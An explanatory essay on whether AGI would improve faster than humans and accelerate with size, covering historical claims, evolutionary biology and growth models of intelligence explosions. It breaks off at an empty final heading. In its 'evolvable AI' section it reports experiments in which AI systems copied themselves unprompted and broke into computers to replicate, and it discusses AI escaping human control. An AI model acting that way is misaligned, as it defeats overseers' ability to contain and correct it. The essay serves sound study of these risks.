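# Would AGI evolve far faster than humans, and would its rate of improvement grow with its size?

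## The claim, its three parts and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including AI research. AI research matters for speed because an AGI could take over the design of its successor, which could then design the next system. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the loop, uses the term broadly, for projects in which people still do almost all the work as well as projects in which AI does all of it. The term also includes both gains that quickly die out and gains that keep growing, so it doesn't by itself imply fast improvement.

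Two other terms do concern speed. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and takeoff speed is how long that transition takes. In an intelligence explosion, AI itself speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

A popular expectation about AGI combines three claims: that it would evolve far faster than humans, that it would change faster the larger it grew, and that the results would look like magic to the people watching. The claims are independent. A system might improve a million times faster than any biological species without accelerating, or it might accelerate and still produce work that people could follow. No single author appears to have made all three claims together, and each has its own history.

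### Early statements

The comparison of speeds is the oldest part of the claim. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler compared the lever, which he took for the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, and marvelled at the "gigantic strides" of machines against the slow progress of animals and plants. The letter is satirical and ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, but it also suggests that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things. Butler noticed that machinery already helped to make machinery, but he thought the day when machines would reproduce without human help was very remote. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) repeats the comparison, describing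 the more advanced machines as "creatures not so much of yesterday as of the last five minutes".

The mathematician John von Neumann brought size into the argument in lectures on automata at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He observed that living things have had descendants far more elaborate than themselves, while machine tools seem to work the other way. A tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because an automaton that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it. Von Neumann designed a way around this on paper. One device reads a coded description of any machine and assembles that machine from loose parts, and another copies descriptions. Given a description of itself, the combination can reproduce, and changing the description can change the offspring.

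Von Neumann concluded from this that there is a critical size. An automaton below it can build only something simpler than itself, but above it construction "can become explosive", with automata producing others more complex and more capable than themselves. He measured complexity by the number of elementary parts, which he called the crudest possible standard, and guessed that the critical size was in the millions, though he admitted he had no good estimate.

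The word "explosive" is easy to misread here, because von Neumann gave no rate. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* treats the result as a minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection, and natural selection has worked slowly above that minimum for billions of years. If two automata are both above the critical size, von Neumann's argument also doesn't imply that the larger one will improve faster.

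The idea of a self-improvement loop comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

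That last step needs more argument than Good gave it, because knowing that a machine can design a better one doesn't tell us how much better the new one will be or how long the next design will take. If each successor improves on its parent by half as much as the parent improved on the grandparent, the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum never reaches 2. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good described, but there would be no explosion. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

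J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin made the fullest early case for speed in *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1991). They predicted that new organisms of human design would emerge within fifty to a hundred years and would then evolve extremely rapidly. They based this on how traits are inherited. In Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit only their parents' genes, not what their parents learned or built up during their lives. The French naturalist Lamarck believed that animals also pass on traits they acquire, so a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Giraffes don't inherit traits this way, but Farmer and Belin pointed out that human culture does work like this, since people pass on what they have learned. Through culture, people went from the emergence of language to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years, a very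 short time by biological standards.

An artificial organism would extend this kind of inheritance from ideas to bodies. Its "genome" would be a computer file, easy to read and change. Farmer and Belin expected people to edit it at first, for commercial purposes, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. Later, the organisms could edit it themselves. Farmer and Belin argued that change would be quick because organisms would pass on acquired improvements directly and innovation would come from design instead of random guessing. This is a reason to expect fast change, but not to expect it to keep accelerating. They also did not tie the pace of change to the size of the organism.

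Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did argue that progress would accelerate. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would drive faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He reasoned that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. Vinge gave no measurements for any of these steps. He also wrote that if his prediction failed, hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the complex design work needed to sustain it.

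The third part of the claim, about onlookers, also comes mainly from Vinge, although the word "magic" recalls Arthur C. Clarke's third law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively different mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

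*Singularity, part 5*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, accepts the speed but disagrees on this point. It argues that a self-improving AI would resemble the scientific community, only faster. The essay imagines a brain made of 100,000 high-end human equivalents, each running 100 times faster than a person. This brain would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year, but it would understand nothing that those people could not have understood given enough centuries. On this view, AI would change when knowledge advances but not the course it takes. The argument assumes that a large enough arrangement of people could simulate any program's way of thinking, a premise Vinge would reject.

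The best-known version of the claim comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Asked about the new software that helped him speak, he warned in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) that full artificial intelligence would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. His warning includes the comparison with humans and the acceleration, but not the link to size.

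Replies came at once, and most were about how soon such AI might arrive. Ben Medlock, a co-founder of SwiftKey, which had helped to build Hawking's software, told the BBC's technology reporter in *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that the field had a long record of over-optimism. Ingram, writing for Imperial College London, counted Murray Shanahan, its professor of cognitive robotics, among the many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. Shanahan set out a more interesting disagreement two months later in a Cambridge talk, *Minds Like Ours*. Shanahan (2015) accepted much of what Hawking said about AI that engineers build from first principles, conceding that it would be hard to predict and control, especially if it could improve its own design. But he held that there were other ways to reach human-level AI.

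### Three meanings of "evolve"

Hawking, like Butler, compared machines with biological evolution. That is an easy standard to beat, because human culture already changes far faster than human genes, and so will anything that people can redesign. A more demanding comparison is between AGI and human science and engineering, which is how people improve things now.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models three of the processes that "evolve" can refer to. Under natural selection, each individual keeps the behaviour it inherited, and the population changes because better-suited individuals leave more copies. Under inherited learning, individuals also improve during their lives and pass the improvement on. Under what the paper calls agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them, keep the best, and decide how widely to search. This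 third process is deliberate redesign, the sense of "evolve" that matters most for AGI.

Lo and Zhao start all three processes from the same population, change the environment, and count the generations until the population has recovered most of the growth it lost. Natural selection can take arbitrarily long, because recovery depends on the few individuals who already behave well multiplying. Inherited learning removes that wait, and deliberate redesign is faster still if learning is effective enough. This ranking agrees with what Farmer and Belin expected, but it comes with conditions they did not state. Redesign moves the population towards whatever the evaluation rewards, so if that target is wrong, a wider search leads to the wrong behaviour sooner. The model also describes recovery towards a fixed best behaviour, so it shows how quickly a gap closes, but not whether improvement can keep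 accelerating without limit.

### Three meanings of "size"

The size of an AI system can mean the size of one model, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the amount of computing used to train it. It can also mean the number of copies running at once, or the total computing power available for training models, running them and testing ideas.

These quantities can change independently. A company that doubles its stock of chips can run twice as many copies of a model without changing the number of parameters. Lo and Zhao recount an example from September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time for about 88 hours, sharing findings as they went. The system was large in its number of copies, but we can't infer the size of the underlying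 model from that number.

More copies need not bring a proportional gain in speed. In Lo and Zhao's model, adding variants always speeds up adaptation, but even in the most favourable case the rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants. In that case, going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds about as much speed as going from 10 to 100. On harder problems, the gain approaches a fixed ceiling.

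A system can also become more capable without growing in any of these senses. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a standard model in which AI labour equals the computing power devoted to the work multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. Better algorithms raise the efficiency while the chips stay the same. If this alone caused an intelligence explosion, the explosion would be called software-driven. Similarly, Butler observed in 1863 that machines often shrink as they improve, as when the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century gave rise to the pocket watch. "It grows as it improves" is therefore a further assumption, which may or may not hold for a particular AI system.

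### Linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

The remaining part of the claim is "the bigger it is, the faster it grows". Suppose three systems each start at size 100. The first adds 10 units every year, which is linear growth. The second adds 10 percent of its current size every year, which is exponential growth. The third grows faster than exponentially because its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, from 10 percent a year at size 100 to 20 percent at size 200, and so on.

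| Year | Adds 10 a year | Adds 10 percent a year | Percentage rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 180 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 613 |
| 15 | 250 | 418 | about 1.6 million |

The exponential system keeps doubling about every seven years. When the percentage growth rate rises with size, the first doubling takes about five and a half years, the second about three, and the third less than two. The three columns are almost the same for the first two years, so a short record may not be enough to tell which kind of growth it is.

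Exponential growth alone is dramatic. Farmer and Belin noted that computing power had increased about a thousandfold every twenty years, and used this rate to estimate when computers would match the human brain. A thousandfold error in their figure for the brain would move the date by only twenty years. Human engineers produced that growth without any machine redesigning itself.

"The bigger it is, the faster it grows" is true of both the exponential column and the faster one, because in each the yearly addition gets larger as the system does. It is also true of some growth that is slower than exponential. If a system's yearly addition equals the square root of its size, it adds 10 at size 100, 20 at size 400 and 100 at size 10,000. The additions get larger, but yearly growth as a percentage of size falls from 10% to 5% to 1%.

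The early statements are vague on this point. Hawking's "ever increasing rate" would fit any of these cases except the linear one. Vinge called the process an "exponential runaway", but his "still-shorter time scale" suggests that each new generation of machines arrives sooner than the last. If each generation also brings the same percentage gain, growth is faster than exponential. Testing the claim requires a stated measure of size and a decision about whether "faster" refers to the amount added or to the percentage. AGI's growth would differ from the ordinary compound growth of a savings account only if its percentage rate rose with its size.

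## What evolutionary biology says about speed and size

Human genes change slowly because a useful gene can spread only to the descendants of its carriers, and a human generation lasts about 25 to 30 years. Suppose 1 percent of a population carries a variant that gives carriers 1 percent more surviving children than non-carriers. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 percent per generation, so the variant needs about 460 generations, or 11,500 to 14,000 years, to reach half the population. That is roughly as long as people have farmed. A 10 percent advantage, which is very large for a human gene, would still need more than a thousand years.

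Ideas travel faster because people can learn them from anyone. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, an essay on how humans and AI might come to evolve together, Rainey (2026) notes that many tools change only gradually, but a tool or practice borrowed from another group can transform the conditions a population lives under within a few generations. Handheld mobile phones went on sale in 1983 and reached most of the world's adults in little more than thirty years, about one human generation.

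Rainey describes present AI in similar terms. When developers retrain a model, they build whatever improved its performance into the next version, which resembles the Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits. Human science and engineering already pass on improvements this way, so an AGI would have to find, test or spread them faster than people do to outpace human progress.

Biology is more useful on the question of size, because biologists have both theory and long experiments on whether larger populations improve faster.

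### Population size and competing improvements

A population's size, which geneticists write as N, corresponds to the number of copies of an AI system, not to the size of one model. In a small population, doubling N doubles the speed of adaptation. Let U be the chance that an individual is born with a new beneficial mutation, and s the advantage it gives. Each generation brings N × U such mutations. Most die out by chance while still rare, and the fraction that survives is roughly s. Each survivor spreads through the whole population and raises the population's fitness, meaning its success at reproducing, by s. Fitness therefore rises by about N × U × s² per generation.

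This stops working once a new beneficial mutation appears before the last one has finished spreading. Bacteria reproduce asexually, by copying themselves, so two good mutations in different lineages can't come together in one descendant. The lineages compete until one displaces the other, and the loser's mutation disappears with it. Biologists call this clonal interference. A larger population produces more beneficial mutations but also loses more of them this way.

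Michael Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (2007), worked out the speed in this situation. Selection uses up the variation in a population by removing the less fit, while new mutations replenish it, some of them in lineages that are still a minority. The balance between the two processes sets the speed v, the gain in fitness per generation:

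v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

N appears only inside a logarithm, so each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount to the speed. In the table, the advantage is 0.01 and the beneficial mutation rate is 0.00001. The first two rows use the proportional rule for small populations, and the others use Desai and Fisher's formula.

| Population | Generations per 1 percent improvement |
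|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | about 410 |
| 10 million | about 300 |
| 100 million | about 230 |
| 1 billion | about 190 |

A population that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 individuals adapts ten times faster, but one that grows from a million to a billion adapts only 2.2 times faster. If a large population doubled every year, its rate of adaptation would rise by the same small amount each year. Raising the mutation rate has a similarly weak, logarithmic effect, so having each individual try more changes would not help much either.

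*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* gives direct evidence of this competition from experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One mutation gave its carriers an advantage of about 9.4 percent over the ancestral strain. In populations that could not exchange genes, its advantage over bacteria living at the same time was much smaller, because those bacteria had acquired other beneficial mutations.

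Exchanging genes reduces the waste, as the title of that experiment indicates. Copies of an AI system also need not compete like asexual bacteria. They can exchange findings, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents did, and developers can merge changes from different versions. The logarithmic rule is therefore a poor forecast for cooperating copies. It is a better guide where improvements can't be combined, such as when two changes to a program conflict and the developers must choose one. Sharing findings also can't recover the effort lost when many copies discover the same thing.

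A large population may even end up less fit than a small one. Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated bacteria on "rugged" fitness landscapes, where several combinations of genes are each fitter than all similar combinations. Each of these is a local peak, and a population on one can reach a higher peak only by first becoming less fit. Large populations reliably took the best step available and often got stuck. Smaller populations' paths depended more on chance, and some reached higher peaks. Faster adaptation can therefore lead to a worse final result, at least when every member of the population climbs by the same rule.

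### Slowing gains and larger bodies

In most evolution experiments, populations have improved more slowly as they became better adapted, whereas many people expect an AI to improve faster as it gets better. Richard Lenski began the best-known of these experiments in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. Every day his laboratory moves one percent of each population to fresh food, which allows between six and seven generations a day. The laboratory also freezes samples, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete against its descendants. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70 percent faster than their ancestor. More than half of that gain had come in the first 10,000 generations.

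The three researchers found that a power law fitted the record better than a curve with a ceiling. Under a power law, gains never stop, but each takes longer than the last. The bacteria therefore kept improving, but their percentage rate of improvement fell, so the improvement was slower than exponential.

Yeast strains show the same pattern. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* tracked how almost every viable yeast strain with one gene deleted adapted to arsenite, a poison. The less fit strains adapted much faster, and starting fitness explained virtually all of the inherited differences in speed.

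The team also looked for genes that affect adaptation itself, such as those controlling how quickly new variation arises. Strains without these genes adapted almost exactly as fast as predicted from their fitness. This is evidence against a biological version of recursive self-improvement, in which a population gets better at adapting, but it covers only single-celled yeast under a handful of stresses. Yeast also has no equivalent of engineers' ability to deliberately improve the tools and methods of research.

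The size of a single organism is a closer match for the number of parameters in one model, and larger organisms usually accumulate genetic changes more slowly, contrary to the popular claim. DNA comparisons of related species show that small mammals such as mice tend to change faster per year than large ones such as elephants and whales. Generation length explains much of the difference. A mouse can breed at about two months old and an elephant only after ten years or so, so mice go through dozens of generations in the time an elephant takes for one. There are exceptions, and metabolism and DNA repair also vary with body size. Most of the genetic changes counted have no effect on fitness, so these comparisons measure the pace of genetic change more directly than the pace of improvement.

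Maximum abundance also falls steeply with body size, according to *Metabolic variation in natural populations of wild yeast*, a study of how wild yeasts grow on different foods. A local population of animals or plants often has only a few hundred or a few thousand members, so it produces few beneficial mutations. AI developers with a fixed number of chips face a similar trade-off, because they can run fewer copies of a larger model. Larger models also need more computing to train, but developers can shorten training by adding chips, whereas large animals have no similar way to mature faster.

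### Selection, learning and deliberate search in one model

In all these experiments, variation came from accidental mutations. Lo and Zhao's model shows how much faster evolution can be with learning and deliberate search.

An example of the model is birds nesting in a valley that floods in some years. In flood years only the birds on high ground raise chicks, and in dry years only those on low ground do. If floods come in 60 percent of years, a lineage that always nests high does best in most years but dies out in the first dry one. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60 percent of its birds nesting on high ground, matching the probability of a flood.

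Any other split costs growth. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret. If p is the probability of a flood and f is the fraction of birds nesting high, the regret is

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when f equals p. If floods used to come in 40 percent of years and now come in 60 percent, birds that keep the old split have a regret of 0.081, so they multiply about 8 percent less per generation than they could. Near the best split, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

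The adaptation rate is the rate at which regret shrinks in the long run. A rate of 0.16 means that about 15 percent of the remaining regret disappears each generation. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of shrinking it, starting each time with one individual in 10,000 that already has the new best behaviour:

- Under Darwinian evolution, the rate is twice the growth advantage of the better-adapted lineage, or 0.16 in this example, but regret barely moves until that rare lineage has become common, which takes more than a hundred generations.
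- Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing a fixed fraction λ of the gap to the best behaviour each generation. The rate is −2 ln(1 − λ), or 0.21 if λ is 10 percent.
- Under agent-directed evolution, that lineage also creates n variants of itself before it learns. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator picks the best one. With a single variant and ρ at one half, the rate is 0.82.

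Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations with these numbers and recorded the average number of generations needed.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Lo and Zhao prove that this order of long-run rates holds if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the growth advantage of the better-adapted lineage. In the example the threshold is 7.8 percent, so learning at 10 percent is only slightly above it. At 5 percent, the Lamarckian rate falls to 0.10, below the Darwinian rate, because poor learners improve just enough that selection stops eliminating them and then close the rest of the gap slowly.

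In the most favourable case for search, where one lucky variant could close the whole gap (ρ = 1), n variants add 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) to the rate. For large n this grows like 2 ln n, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 multiplies the gain by about 1.9. On a harder problem, where no variant can close more than half of the gap, a single variant achieves a rate of 0.82, and even infinitely many would raise it only to 1.60.

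When variants take resources to make and test, there is a best number to make. In the example, if each variant takes a tenth of the resources that a generation's learning does, making three gives the most improvement for the resources used. Three is also the fastest number if the agent must test variants one after another and each generation's length is proportional to the resources it uses, because more variants would then delay each generation by more than they improved it. An agent gains speed from thousands of variants only if it can test them in parallel.

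If the evaluator wrongly rewards a split of 55 percent when the best is 60, the searching lineage converges on 55 as quickly as it would have on 60. Its score keeps rising while its real regret settles at about 0.005. Natural selection still corrects the population as a whole, because the birds that already nest at 60 percent leave more offspring, but in the long run it takes about 68 generations to halve the remaining loss. With a worse target of 50 percent, it takes only about 17, so smaller evaluation errors last longer, although they do less harm.

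Lo and Zhao hold λ and ρ constant throughout, so a lineage that has closed most of its gap learns and searches no better than when it started. Improvement would accelerate only if it raised λ, raised ρ or made search less demanding. The model also measures time in generations, which could be of any length.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

Biologists have recently argued over whether AI could start to evolve outside human control, and how quickly. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels opened the debate with *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). In the abstract, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which whatever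 is best at copying itself spreads.

Their reasons for expecting speed go somewhat beyond those Farmer and Belin gave in 1991. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that they point to model merges and to add-on modules that carry useful changes from one model to another. They also note that language models can draw on vast public code libraries and reason about which new function would help. They compare this to bacteria borrowing resistance genes from other lineages. Such borrowing would remove much of the waste that clonal interference causes, so it is a sound reason to expect AI to adapt faster than asexual microbes. It doesn't establish a rate, and neither does Steels's remark, in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that the potential speed is "deeply alarming".

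They treat size as a threshold, suggesting that the point at which AI becomes complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity may matter more than AGI. This is close to von Neumann's critical size, and like von Neumann, they do not claim that a system further above the threshold would evolve faster.

Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, is evidence that software can evolve without human direction. Self-replicating programs in Tierra competed for memory and processor time. Parasites appeared that lacked their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Nobody had specified any of this as a goal. The programs were tiny and lived in a closed environment, so Tierra shows that selection works in software but not how fast a large AI system would change.

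The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July with *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but denies that it is close. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that this is breeding, because the program's human designers chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive. He says the same of a market with thousands of developers and users, since medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan and the crops stayed domesticated.

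Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farming fails because farmers never selected for intelligence. Breeding a cow for milk doesn't make it better at escaping, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people keep control. Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. His example shows that skill in one domain can grow without any drive to escape, but it is weaker evidence about systems that can write software and operate computers.

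In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. For copying to lead to evolution, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect which of them spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that auditors look for autonomous copying, persistent inherited changes, sources of variation, selection pressures, and access to outside resources such as cloud servers.

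In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that evolution in the wild could give AI systems drives of their own, but only after "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". Whether that is reassuring depends on how long a round takes. A million rounds take about 2,700 years at one a day, but less than two years at one a minute. Retraining a large model takes far longer than a minute, but a small program that edits its own instructions might not.

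Boudry also doubts that a rogue AI could improve so quickly that nobody had time to respond. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that decades of competition between computer viruses and antivirus software have produced no permanent winner. The opponents in these precedents can mostly adapt at comparable speeds. Boudry mentions one exception, the large animals that humans helped drive to extinction at the end of the last ice age. Humans could change their hunting methods within a lifetime, much faster than the animals could evolve defences. He replies that feral AI would not have such slow opponents, because it would have to compete with domesticated AI.

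## Equations for a system that improves itself

In Lo and Zhao's model a lineage never becomes better at learning or searching. A system that improves itself does, so its rate of improvement has to depend on how capable it already is. The simplest equation with this property is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is a measure of capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the time scale. The exponent p controls how strongly current capability affects that rate. When A doubles, the rate stays the same if p is 0, doubles if p is 1, and quadruples if p is 2.

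### One exponent, three kinds of growth

Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(p−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

| p | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 4 years | 1,023 years |
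| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | just under 2 years |

When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential. If p is 0.5, the speed rises with the square root of size, and a system that starts at 1 follows the curve A = (1 + 0.414t)² and reaches about 26 after ten years. If p is below zero, even the amount added each year shrinks, as it did for Lenski's bacteria.

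When p equals 1, growth is exponential. The same starting system reaches 2 after one year and 1,024 after ten.

When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With p at 2, the curve is A = 1/(1 − t/2), which reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, 20 after 1.9 years and 200 after 1.99 years. It passes every finite value before the end of year two, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. An exponent only slightly above 1 also produces a singularity, but later. At 1.1, it comes after about 15 years.

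The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. People who use these equations expect them to stop being accurate before the singularity, much as a population stops growing exponentially when food runs out. They claim only that the accelerating curve might fit for a while and that A might rise by many orders of magnitude in that time.

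### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models derive p from the economics of research. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ describes how the rate of progress scales with the number of researchers, and is unrelated to the learning fraction that Lo and Zhao also call λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones kept λ at or below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's results and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

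With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. Whenever ideas get harder to find, this exponent is below 1 and progress is slower than exponential. Jones attributed technology's exponential growth to population growth, which technology had itself made possible. If research labour grows by a steady percentage each year, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that percentage. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.5, 2 percent more research labour every year sustains 3 percent annual growth in technology.

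Now let AI do all the research, so that labour is computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which the AI uses it. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. The reason is a loop. An AI that becomes 1 percent more efficient supplies 1 percent more research labour, and sustained growth in labour brings r times as much growth in efficiency. If r is above 1, the loop returns more than went into it and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

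Size could mean the stock of chips or the number of parameters in a model, and only the first appears in the equation. Doubling the stock of chips multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ at every level of efficiency, but it leaves p unchanged. A developer with more chips would therefore improve its AI faster, but whether that improvement then accelerated would still depend on r.

Intelligence also stays fixed in this model, because a more efficient AI means more copies of the same ability. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent. The lower bound holds only if the model's other assumptions do, including the assumption that more AI researchers can make progress on the same chips.

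### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put numbers into this equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the history of three subfields of AI research. With these values, r and p both come to about 1.39, which is a coincidence.

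If A doubles, the AI research workforce doubles with it, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Together these make the rate 1.31 times as high, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements alone now double the efficiency of AI training. The percentage growth rate has risen tenfold after 8.5 doublings. To keep the sum simple they count nine:

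4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.2 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

At ten times the present pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. All the doublings together, including the later ones, would take only about 19 months, so the tenfold mark lies less than two months before the equation's singularity. The equation deserves little trust in that part of the curve. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and that real research can't turn unlimited labour into unlimited progress, because some problems have to be solved in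 sequence.

The calculation deliberately ignores limits on computing power and data. By the ninth doubling, AI labour has grown about 500-fold but the stock of chips has not grown, and the additional AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. The calculation also ignores the time each round of training takes, although its last doubling lasts only about 16 days. It could also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over the research.

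The λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones assumed that it would at most double. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the things that could slow an intelligence explosion. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. If β were also low enough to keep r at 1.39, progress would still accelerate but would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

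Small changes in the parameters matter less at the beginning than the word "explosion" suggests. With the published values, A grows a thousandfold in about 18 months. With r at 1, this would take 45 months, and with λ lowered to 0.91, which makes r 0.9, it would take about 63 months. Progress slows down in the last case, but A still grows a thousandfold in little more than five years because the first doubling is so short.

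The calculation also assumes that research labour rises in proportion to A. This is straightforward if A measures how cheaply an AI runs, since halving the cost lets a developer run twice as many copies. But the estimates behind the calculation are of training efficiency, and more efficient training produces a more capable system rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that these gains are equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. This could understate the effect of the gains as well as overstate it. Even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, and gains in capability would then matter more than they do in the model.

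### Solomonoff's model of 1985

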